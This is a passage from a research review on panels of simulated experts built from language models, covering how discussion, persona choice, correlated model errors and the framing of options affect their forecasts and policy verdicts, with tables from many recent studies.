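| Malware reverse engineer | 180 | 575 | 175 | 575 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 550 | 180 | 580 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 575 | 170 | 575 |
| Security compliance officer | 180 | 575 | 170 | 560 |

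Clarifying the question moved eight of the ten estimates by about $400,000. Among panelists who read it the same way, the choice of persona and model changed the estimate by at most $30,000. An analyst who saw only the original results might have concluded that four out of five security experts, on two independent models, expect ransoms well under $200,000, when the panelists had actually agreed on how to read a worksheet.

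One persona, the defensive specialist, dissented on both models. This may be a real effect of the role, although with one dissenter on each panel, both would be the same persona by chance one time in five.

Discussion made matters worse on the Opus panel, although it ought to be good at resolving this kind of misunderstanding. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the others. The defensive specialist then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, with the explanation "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." If the other four kept their estimates, the panel's mean fell from $254,000 to $194,000, even further from the human figure.

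The mediator probably had no argument to pass on, because the Opus panelists never mentioned in their written rationales that they had chosen between the two figures. The choice appears only in their reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the same specialist kept its high estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed ransom size with the probability of payment. The panel needed that argument, but the specialist made it in the last round, too late for anyone on the panel to read it.

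The panelists' discussion did not reveal the ambiguity. Lorenz and Fritz found it because they could inspect the traces and rerun the question cheaply, which is an advantage over a human study.

### Discussion between different models

Forecasts of real events provide a more direct test, because researchers can score the group before and after it talks. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models in each group forecast separately, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. No group used expert personas. The members either all had the full background information or each had a different part of it.

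The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

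Discussion improved forecasts by 0.020, or about 4%, when the panelists were different models with shared information. Forecasts got slightly worse when the panelists were copies of a single model, as they usually are in simulated expert panels, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The positive result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for their number. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the result's p-value was 0.017. The difference between mixed and same-model groups is a little more convincing. With shared information, mixed groups changed by 0.040 more in the right direction, which is roughly 2.5 standard errors based on the published figures.

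The study also could not test whether discussion pools information. Its background material was Gemini's summaries of Metaculus comments, which did not significantly improve the models' forecasts, so dividing the summaries among panelists left them nothing useful to exchange. The benefit for mixed groups must have come from something else, perhaps from one model catching another's mistake. But as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the study did not measure whether the models' errors differed.

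### Discussion between panelists with different evidence

Discussion can improve the forecasts of copies of one model when each copy has different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Three panelists, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, received the most relevant half of the documents on each question, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The panel's Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.178 after the panelists read one another's forecasts and reasons.

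Discussion helped only when panelists shared their reasons. When they exchanged only their forecasts, the score was 0.211, no better than with no discussion. The other panelists can infer from a forecast of 80% that someone has found something, but not what it is or whether they already know it. A third round of discussion made the score worse, raising it to 0.196.

These results are the best evidence that discussion can help a same-model panel, but the 0.178 score was better than average. Over three runs, the score after discussion averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. A panel in which everyone had all the documents scored 0.193 after discussion, so the benefit of dividing them up is uncertain. The improvement from discussion itself is better supported, because it appeared in the average of repeated runs on GPT-5.4 mini and on DeepSeek-V3.2, where the score fell from 0.184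 to 0.163.

The comparison with a single forecaster is less favorable. One direct answer from GPT-5.4 mini, using the same pool of documents, scored 0.201, slightly better than the divided panel before discussion. Part of the improvement from discussion therefore made up for accuracy lost by hiding documents from each panelist. The final score also depended on giving more weight to the most confident panelists. With equal weights, it was 0.196.

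### A chair with the final word

Some panels let one panelist decide. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, studied the effect of giving that panelist a personality. They simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and the chair chose what to do. The agents' case reports and risk assessments were identical in every run. Only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed.

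| Chair's persona | Chose to operate now | All three runs of a case agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The chair's persona mainly changed the timing of surgery. The avoidant chair intended surgery in 88% of runs but nearly always ordered more tests first, while every other chair intended surgery in all runs.

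The autocratic and avoidant chairs usually reached the same decision when the researchers repeated a case, which makes them look more reliable, but their agreement beyond chance did not increase. A chair that operates 93% of the time will usually agree with itself whatever the evidence is. If each run were a random draw with those odds, all three runs would match in about 80% of cases (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). In the terms that Bai and colleagues borrow from Daniel Kahneman, the personas reduced *noise*, the scatter among judgments of the same case, but added *bias*, a shift of all judgments in one direction. Bias here means a shift away from the chair without a persona, since nobody has yet graded which decisions were medically right.

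One patient had trouble walking, signs of fluid build-up in the brain, and moderate compression in the neck. The neutral chair, which had no persona, reached a different conclusion in each of three runs, recommending surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair ordered the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, doctors performed that operation, but the patient kept getting worse over the following year, and they then treated the fluid with a shunt. An analyst who ran the panel three times would have seen that the case was uncertain with the neutral chair, but not with the autocratic one.

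Some of the effect comes from following direct instructions, because the prompts told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and the avoidant chair to prefer not to operate. Bai and colleagues therefore tested another version that described only character, such as a fear of complaints, and did not mention treatment or tests. With this version, the autocratic effect was 57% of its original size and the avoidant effect was 76%. The effects had the same direction on a second model, but this was a small check of ten cases, each run once.

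A chair's attitude to risk bears directly on whether to operate now, and no other vote can offset it. That gives it much more influence than the neutral biographies had in the European inflation study, where using the panel's median limited the effect of any one economist. A policy panel has the same weakness if a "cautious senior official" writes the final recommendation.

### Better arguments or a pull toward the average

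When panelists converge after feedback, they may have learned something from it, merely moved toward the group, or changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by having five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with only the others' answers, or with their answers and reasoning.

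| Second answer | Changed answers | Individual accuracy where copies disagreed | Accuracy of the majority on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Saw others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed without any discussion, so counting every change as persuasion would greatly overstate how much panelists persuade each other. Reading the other panelists' reasoning made individuals more accurate, but it didn't make the group's majority answer more accurate overall. Compared with having panelists reconsider alone, it corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

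Reading the others' reasoning did not reliably lead copies to the right answer either. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched once it read their reasoning. It went from wrong to right in 30% of these cases, from right to wrong in 34%, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one may judge arguments better. Li and colleagues found larger gains from discussion with stronger models.

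*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged. It models a panelist's belief as a set of weights, one for each option, and adds one to an option's weight for each peer who chooses it. Suppose every panelist starts with a weight of 3 on "hold" and 2 on "cut", a 60% belief in holding interest rates. If five peers answer according to this belief, an average of three will choose "hold", which brings the average weights to 6 and 4, still a 60% belief. The panel may drift toward either answer in any one run, but the average belief in the right answer over many runs stays where it started, a property that mathematicians call a *martingale*.

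This model leaves out arguments, because a panelist counts the others' answers without judging their reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a result by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that discussion can beat a vote when one answer points strongly to the truth and the others build on it. The benefit depends mainly on whether panelists can recognize a good argument. They can't do so if the argument never gets into the summary, as happened in the ransom case.

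The panelists' explanations suggest a strong pull toward the average. In the ransomware study, about half of the simulated experts' rationales cited the panel mean or the feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human ones. Half of the rationales came from the first round, before there was any feedback on the question, so nearly every second-round rationale probably cited one or the other. Lorenz and Fritz note that the humans also moved toward the mean but didn't write it down. But the Opus panel moved further. Its measure of spread fell from 0.49 to 0.19, while the humans' fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

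A comparison with human groups supports the same conclusion. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 groups that had worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started with a real participant's answer. Among the groups where every human had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated versions did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

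Much of that agreement arose without discussion. With the other members' messages hidden, the reasoning groups still reached full agreement 91% of the time, so copies of the model mostly arrived at the same answer separately. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut full agreement from 87% to 31%. An analyst who sees only the final answers can't tell whether the members agreed through discussion or separately.

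Language models don't always conform to a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a set of tasks conformed to the group 10.4% of the time, compared with the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch measured in people. But each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Expert panels usually address hard questions, where conformity is most likely.

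Agreement between panelists may also be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after they switched from their own answer to the majority's. The models still represented the premise behind their original answer, even when the researchers removed that answer from the prompt. This suggests that a model can change its stated answer without discarding the reasoning behind the old one, though such an internal trace isn't a private opinion in the human sense.

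Discussion can also reduce the variety of points panelists raise, which is part of what makes their reasons useful. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) broke simulated discussions of news stories into single claims. The number of different claims fell by about a third over four stages in Delphi and two similar formats that repeatedly pool everyone's answers. Passing ideas from one panelist to the next, as in written brainstorming, avoided this decline. Adding each method's extra instructions for participants raised the number of different claims in every format but reduced agreement.

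An analyst who runs a discussion should therefore keep the first-round estimates and rationales. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between underlying models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

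## How many independent opinions a panel contains

Keeping panelists apart stops them from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake separately. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one neighborhood, and their correction for it also works for panels.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

Suppose nine forecasters each miss next year's inflation by about 1 percentage point. If their errors are independent, some forecasts are too high and others too low, and the mean typically misses by only a third of a point. If all nine overlooked the same energy shock, they all miss in the same direction, and the mean is no better than any one of them.

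Most panels fall somewhere in between. Let each of *k* panelists have errors with variance σ² across many questions, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two panelists. The variance of the panel's mean error combines *k* variances with *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

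The mean of *n* independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For nine panelists with *r* = 0.391, the formula gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent opinions. In the inflation example, their mean would miss by about 0.68 points, instead of the 0.33 expected if all nine were independent. A panel of 2,368, the size of the European inflation panel, would contain only 1.1 independent opinions at *r* = 0.9, a value assumed here for illustration. At that correlation, the first ten panelists provide 1.10 independent opinions and the other 2,358 add only 0.01.

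n_eff never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel is. When all the correlations are equal, *r* is the share of each panelist's error variance that all panelists share, and averaging reduces only the rest. The limit is about 2.6 independent opinions when *r* is 0.391 and about 1.1 when *r* is 0.9.

The correlation should be measured between the panelists' errors rather than their answers, because two good forecasters often agree when both are close to the truth, which does no harm. The formula also does not account for constant bias. If every panelist forecasts inflation one point too high in every round and their remaining errors are independent, *r* is zero and n_eff equals *k*, but the panel's mean is still one point too high.

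### Nine models and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations of a situation. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

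| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between models' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of opinions, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
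| Effective number of opinions, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The formula assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation, but on MNLI the pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli checked the result with the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the models' combined error follows one shared pattern. This eigenvalue would be 1 if the nine models' errors were uncorrelated and 9 if they were identical. It was 4.17, and dividing the nine models by 4.17 gives 2.16 independent opinions, almost the same as the formula's 2.18.

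The "expected" row draws on Condorcet's 1785 theorem that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if voters are each right more often than not and vote independently. Kohli estimated how often each model gives each label, depending on the correct label and on how much people disagreed about the item. A simulation then drew nine independent votes at those rates, 10,000 times per item.

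The 94% for MNLI is an average of the accuracy that independence would imply at each level of agreement, weighted by how often the real panel reached that level. Someone who saw the votes and assumed they were independent would expect the majority to be right 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Nine independent models would probably score below 94%, because they would agree less often than the real panel did.

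All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. That is an error rate of 9.1%, whereas independent votes would imply about 0.02%. Unanimous votes were still more accurate than split ones, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences, but ambiguity can't be the main explanation. Every model gave a wrong label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent opinions.

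Kohli got the human figures of 4.0 to 5.8 by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled human answers, rather than using real panels. The draws are independent once the item is fixed, but they amount to far fewer than ten effective opinions because some items mislead many people at once. The human range is therefore a fairer benchmark than nine, and the models still have only about half as many effective opinions.

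Other ways of counting the votes helped little. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy raised the MNLI result by 0.2 points, and no method that worked consistently closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't help either. New wording, a reversed order of labels and a higher temperature all left n_eff between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

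These are classification tasks, and the panelists are different models, not personas on one model. Kohli notes that personas could in principle change the correlations but didn't test this. Personas on one model share all their weights, which is a reason to expect a higher *r* than among nine models from seven families, though different roles might lower it somewhat.

Adding models barely changes the count. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets and found that 32 models were equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent opinions. They also argue that the number depends on what the panel is for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, Kohli's method treats votes for the second and third labels as the same error. When Li and colleagues instead compared the panel's split of votes with the human split, the 32 models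 did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 random people. A measure of how many different directions the errors take gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel may therefore express a wider range of views than its accuracy suggests.

Choosing panelists for variety as well as accuracy helped slightly. In panels of the five or seven most accurate models, replacing one or two with less accurate but less redundant models raised the last measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Li and colleagues chose and scored the replacements on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

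### Shared errors on exams and forecasts

Models from different companies make the same mistakes on many other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

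More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, an analyst who builds a panel from the best available models should expect more overlap than the variety of developers suggests. Outside exam questions, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

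The correlation was higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent opinions. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the correlation was 0.78. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that the correlation doesn't capture.

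Part of the 0.77 comes from the unpredictability of events. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If three forecasters correctly give each of several events a 70% chance, their errors are identical, so *r* is 1 and the three count as one opinion. A low n_eff means that more forecasters of the same kind won't help much, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are bad. Because the correlation depends partly on how predictable the events are, the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters are only a rough comparison. They come from other research, not from these 568 questions.

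### What repeated calls to one system achieve

Averaging repeated runs can improve forecasts even without different models or roles. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, reasons about what it finds and gives a probability. Averaging ten runs per question lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 on a set of questions from ForecastBench. In a larger test with 1,610 prediction-market questions, the score fell steeply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen.

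An identity due to Krogh and Vedelsby, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explains the gain. For forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₖ with mean *p̄*, and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0,

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The squared error of a panel's mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If runs of the same system give 50%, 60% and 70% for the same question, the differences come from chance in the wording and the searches. Averaging removes this variance and leaves the 60% that the system tends to give.

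This kind of improvement soon levels off. If the runs vary independently around the system's typical forecast, extrapolating from the two published scores gives about 0.1135 for unlimited runs, only 0.0005 better than ten. The remaining error comes from the typical forecast itself and the unpredictability of events. Each run of this system does its own search, so some of the gain may come from runs finding different articles. But none of the gain requires an expert role, and a panel of ten personas would get a similar benefit just from being ten calls. The no-persona baseline therefore needs as many calls as the panel.

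The identity also shows why a panel's benefit from averaging is a poor measure of its quality. Suppose two personas give an event probabilities of 40% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Their mean forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, so averaging reduces the error by 0.04. Two plain calls that both forecast 60% gain nothing from averaging, but their error is also 0.16. The panel's gain only offsets the higher average error of its individual forecasts.

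A simple correction improved Alur and colleagues' system more than repetition did. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so the researchers used a fixed formula to move every averaged forecast away from 50%. This improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 without adding any information about the events.

Having a model combine the ten forecasts worked only when the model could look for more evidence. A supervisor that read the forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Another supervisor, which identified the points of disagreement and searched for facts to settle them, scored 0.1125.

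### Forecasts from different models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) drew attention to pooling forecasts from different models. It took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions, and Douven (2026) reports in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. A test with 31 questions can miss a sizable difference, but the models could not have memorized the answers because the questions were about future events.

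Larger studies have since found real but limited gains. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 forecasters on ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups. They set aside the most accurate forecaster in each group and paired up the others, making 1,121 pairs. A simple mean of the two forecasts was at least as good as both members in 66% of pairs. A weighted sum, with weights learned from separate questions, did at least as well as both in 96%. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights matched or beat the group's most accurate forecaster.

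That last result depends on knowing which pair to pick. Across all pairs, 28% matched the strongest forecaster when the weights were learned, and 6% did when the forecasts were simply averaged. The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that tended to be too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that such corrections don't generally explain the result. Adding a third model helped in one more group, and using four or five didn't help further.

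Aitchison and colleagues asked how best to divide five forecasts per question among several models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Its forecasts were also the least similar to the others'. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used 113 questions, gave no confidence intervals, and picked the best of 101 combinations on those same questions. There is firmer support for the principle that choosing a panel should take into account how correlated the models' errors are, as well as how accurate each model is. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate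 models form the best panel if their errors are independent, and argues that this no longer holds when errors are correlated.

Douven's study combined 15 models' forecasts on prediction-market questions. Two methods learned how to combine the models from 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, both beat every single model and all the standard averages. A logistic regression did about as well as a neural network, so the benefit seems to come from weighting the models well. Leakage of answers into the training data distorted comparisons between models. Large commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than small ones on the full set, but only 8.9% more accurate on questions resolved after all the models' training had ended.

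Some of the newest tests show no gain from combining models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, against 88.3% for the best single model, at ten times the cost. The best possible committee, picked with hindsight, reached only 89.4%. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), four current models from four developers forecast 144 prediction-market questions from identical search results. The average of their forecasts was no better than the forecasts of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.176 for the market's prices (lower is better).

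These results conflict less than they seem to. Averaging usually beats a typical member of the group, but beating the best member is much harder, especially with equal weights. Also, some of the forecasters that Peng and colleagues paired had received different prompts or information, whereas Tao and colleagues gave every model the same pages. Changing the search service altered one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models. An AI judge that knew the outcomes reviewed the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed almost three times as much of the gap to public facts the models never saw as to facts they misread.

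A less accurate forecaster can still add information if its errors differ from those of the existing forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical model. After calibration, the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet combining all four models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35%. The models had not seen the existing forecasts. When Tiwari and colleagues showed them those forecasts first, the measured benefit of combining fell by about half. The human medians in the European inflation panel's prompt may have had a similar effect.

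## How framing and the list of options shape policy verdicts

An analyst can check whether panelists share mistakes only if there is a right answer to compare theirs with, and policy questions usually don't have one. If simulated economists vote to hold interest rates and the central bank does hold them, the analyst can see what happens over the next year, but not what would have happened after a cut. Even if both outcomes were known, people could disagree about how much unemployment to accept for a given fall in inflation.

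A policy panel also can't recommend anything outside its list of options. The table shows five ways to steer a panel on interest rates without changing the economic data.

| Part of the prompt | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Should the bank tighten policy? | Should the bank protect households from rising prices? |
| Gain or loss | A 60% chance that a hold brings inflation to target | A 40% chance that a hold fails to bring inflation to target |
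| Order and labels | A. Raise, B. Hold | A. Hold, B. Raise |
| Extremes | Cut, hold, raise by 0.25 points | Hold, raise by 0.25 points, raise by 0.5 points |
| Omissions | Raise, hold, cut | Raise, hold, cut, change the inflation target |

Leaving out the best option should change the panel's verdict, but describing the same odds as a gain rather than a loss should not. Adding more personas won't average out either effect, because the panelists all read the same question and options.

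### Two ventilator panels with the same verdict

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) asked two simulated ethics panels how an English health authority should allocate ventilators in a crisis. The authority has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients to need one within 72 hours. Both panels ran on OpenAI's o3 model and had six members, who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four fixed options. Both included a nurse, a consequentialist, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist.

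| Option | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank patients by chance of survival, reassess every 48 hours, and reallocate the ventilator if a patient gets worse | Nurse, consequentialist | – |
| 2. Rank patients by the same score, with a lottery for ties over the last ventilator that favors deprived areas and health staff | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
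| 3. Rank patients once and never withdraw a ventilator to give it to someone else | – | Virtue ethicist, Kantian philosopher |
| 4. As Option 1, with an extra point for essential workers | – | – |

Option 2 won by four votes to two both times, but for different reasons. On the first panel, the Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to save another comes close to intentional killing, and the care ethicist worried about families' trust. On the second, the legal adviser argued that English law doesn't support such a withdrawal. Three of the four shared members changed their votes. (Zohny's abstract has all four changing their positions, but the disability-rights advocate voted for Option 2 both times.)

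Option 2 may be the best of the four, supported by good reasons from several moral theories. However, a single model wrote all the speeches, so the reasons don't come from independent sources. Zohny points out that o3 may lean toward solutions that seem fair or uncontroversial. In that case, Option 2 might have won with almost any set of personas.

The wording of the options may also have influenced the vote. Zohny describes the winning policy, Option 2, as one that avoids withdrawing ventilators for reallocation, and several personas supported it for that reason, but Option 2 does not mention withdrawal. Options 1 and 4 allow it and Option 3 forbids it, so the personas apparently assumed that Option 2 forbids it too. The scenario also called for a "lawful and ethically defensible" protocol, which made legality a criterion before any lawyer joined the panel.

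If Option 2 does rule out withdrawal, it is nearly the same policy as Option 3. Both use the same survival score, and they differ only when patients tie for the last ventilator. Together they won four votes to two on the first panel and six to none on the second. A ballot on withdrawal alone would have shown a shift to unanimity, but the result of the four-option ballot did not change.

The panels' agreement could also be due to chance. Zohny ran each panel only once and acknowledges that two debates can't show how consistent the outcome is. Two panels that picked among four options at random would agree one time in four. Both panels chose Option 2, but at the usual 5% level, that result is compatible with a panel that chooses it only 22% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

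The changed votes are just as hard to interpret. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post, Zohny attributes the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's arguments. But the nurse gave clinical reasons, such as preserving the bond with the patient, and might also have switched if the first panel had been run again. Separating these explanations would require running each panel many times and adding a no-persona baseline.

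The consequentialist's figures are a reason to doubt that the arguments determined the votes. In the first debate, it estimated that Option 1 would save six to nine more people than rules without reallocation. In the second, it estimated that choosing Option 2 would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or at most about one of the scenario's 58 patients. The scenario gave no survival rates, so neither figure came from the evidence. Zohny calls the revised reasoning "adaptively convenient".

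Some panel members proposed policies that weren't among the options. The disability-rights advocate described Option 2 as only the least damaging, and recommended recalibrated survival scores with a lottery as the main method. In the first debate, the nurse suggested a trial of five to seven days on the ventilator, with adjustments for disabled patients. A hospital board might learn more from these proposals than from the vote, which couldn't record them. Zohny suggests letting personas amend the options in future versions.

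### When one agent writes the options for the others

A system can also have the model draft the options, which moves the same problem to an earlier step. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o agents to predict the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An Analyst agent uses futures prices to estimate the odds markets give to a rise or a cut. An Economist agent then drafts three options, typically a dovish one with lower rates, a neutral one and a hawkish one with higher rates, with a rationale for each. Three Member agents, modeled on clusters of real committee members, study economic data, business reports from the Fed's regional districts and policymakers' own rate projections. They discuss the options and vote.

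If the Economist's draft omits an option, therefore, no member can vote for it. In September 2024, the Fed cut rates by half a point. If the draft had offered only a quarter-point cut, a hold and a quarter-point rise, no member could have chosen the half-point cut. FedSight's best version predicted 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 correctly, and its average error implies that it missed the other one by a quarter of a point. An incomplete list could explain that miss, but so could a misjudgment by the members.

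Hou and colleagues could score the system because a prediction of what a committee will do can be checked against its decision, unlike advice to the committee. The system was right at 15 of the 16 meetings, a good result given that always predicting a hold would have been right at 9. But this doesn't show that the personas or the debate helped, because the panel's members also saw the market's odds. A fair test would compare the panel with a forecast copied from those odds. All four rate rises in the test also came before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data end, so the model may have seen those outcomes in training.

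When a list has a dovish option, a hawkish option and one in between, the middle one looks moderate. Consumer research has found that people often prefer a product when it sits between two more extreme ones, a tendency called the *compromise effect*. A panel with the same tendency would favor a hold when given FedSight's usual list, where it is the middle option, but a quarter-point cut if the choices were a hold, a quarter-point cut and a half-point cut. FedSight's accuracy can't rule this out, because a hold was the right answer at most of the meetings.

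### Fifteen models and a panel of leading economists

A rating scale is also a list of options. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 language models with leading economists on 885 propositions about subjects such as trade, taxes and finance. The propositions came from the Clark Center, a research center in Chicago that has polled the economists since 2011. Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

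The models gave the economists' most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. Individual economists gave it 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. As in the opinion surveys, the models were better at giving the typical answer than at reproducing the range of answers.

| Answer | All economists | Economists with an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
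| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | – | Not offered |

Part of the difference comes from the list of options, which let the economists but not the models decline to give an opinion. Leaving out the economists who declined narrows the gap for "agree" and widens it for "strongly agree", which the models hardly ever chose. Anyone who treats "strongly agree" as a clear mandate would almost never find one on a panel of such models, however strong the case.

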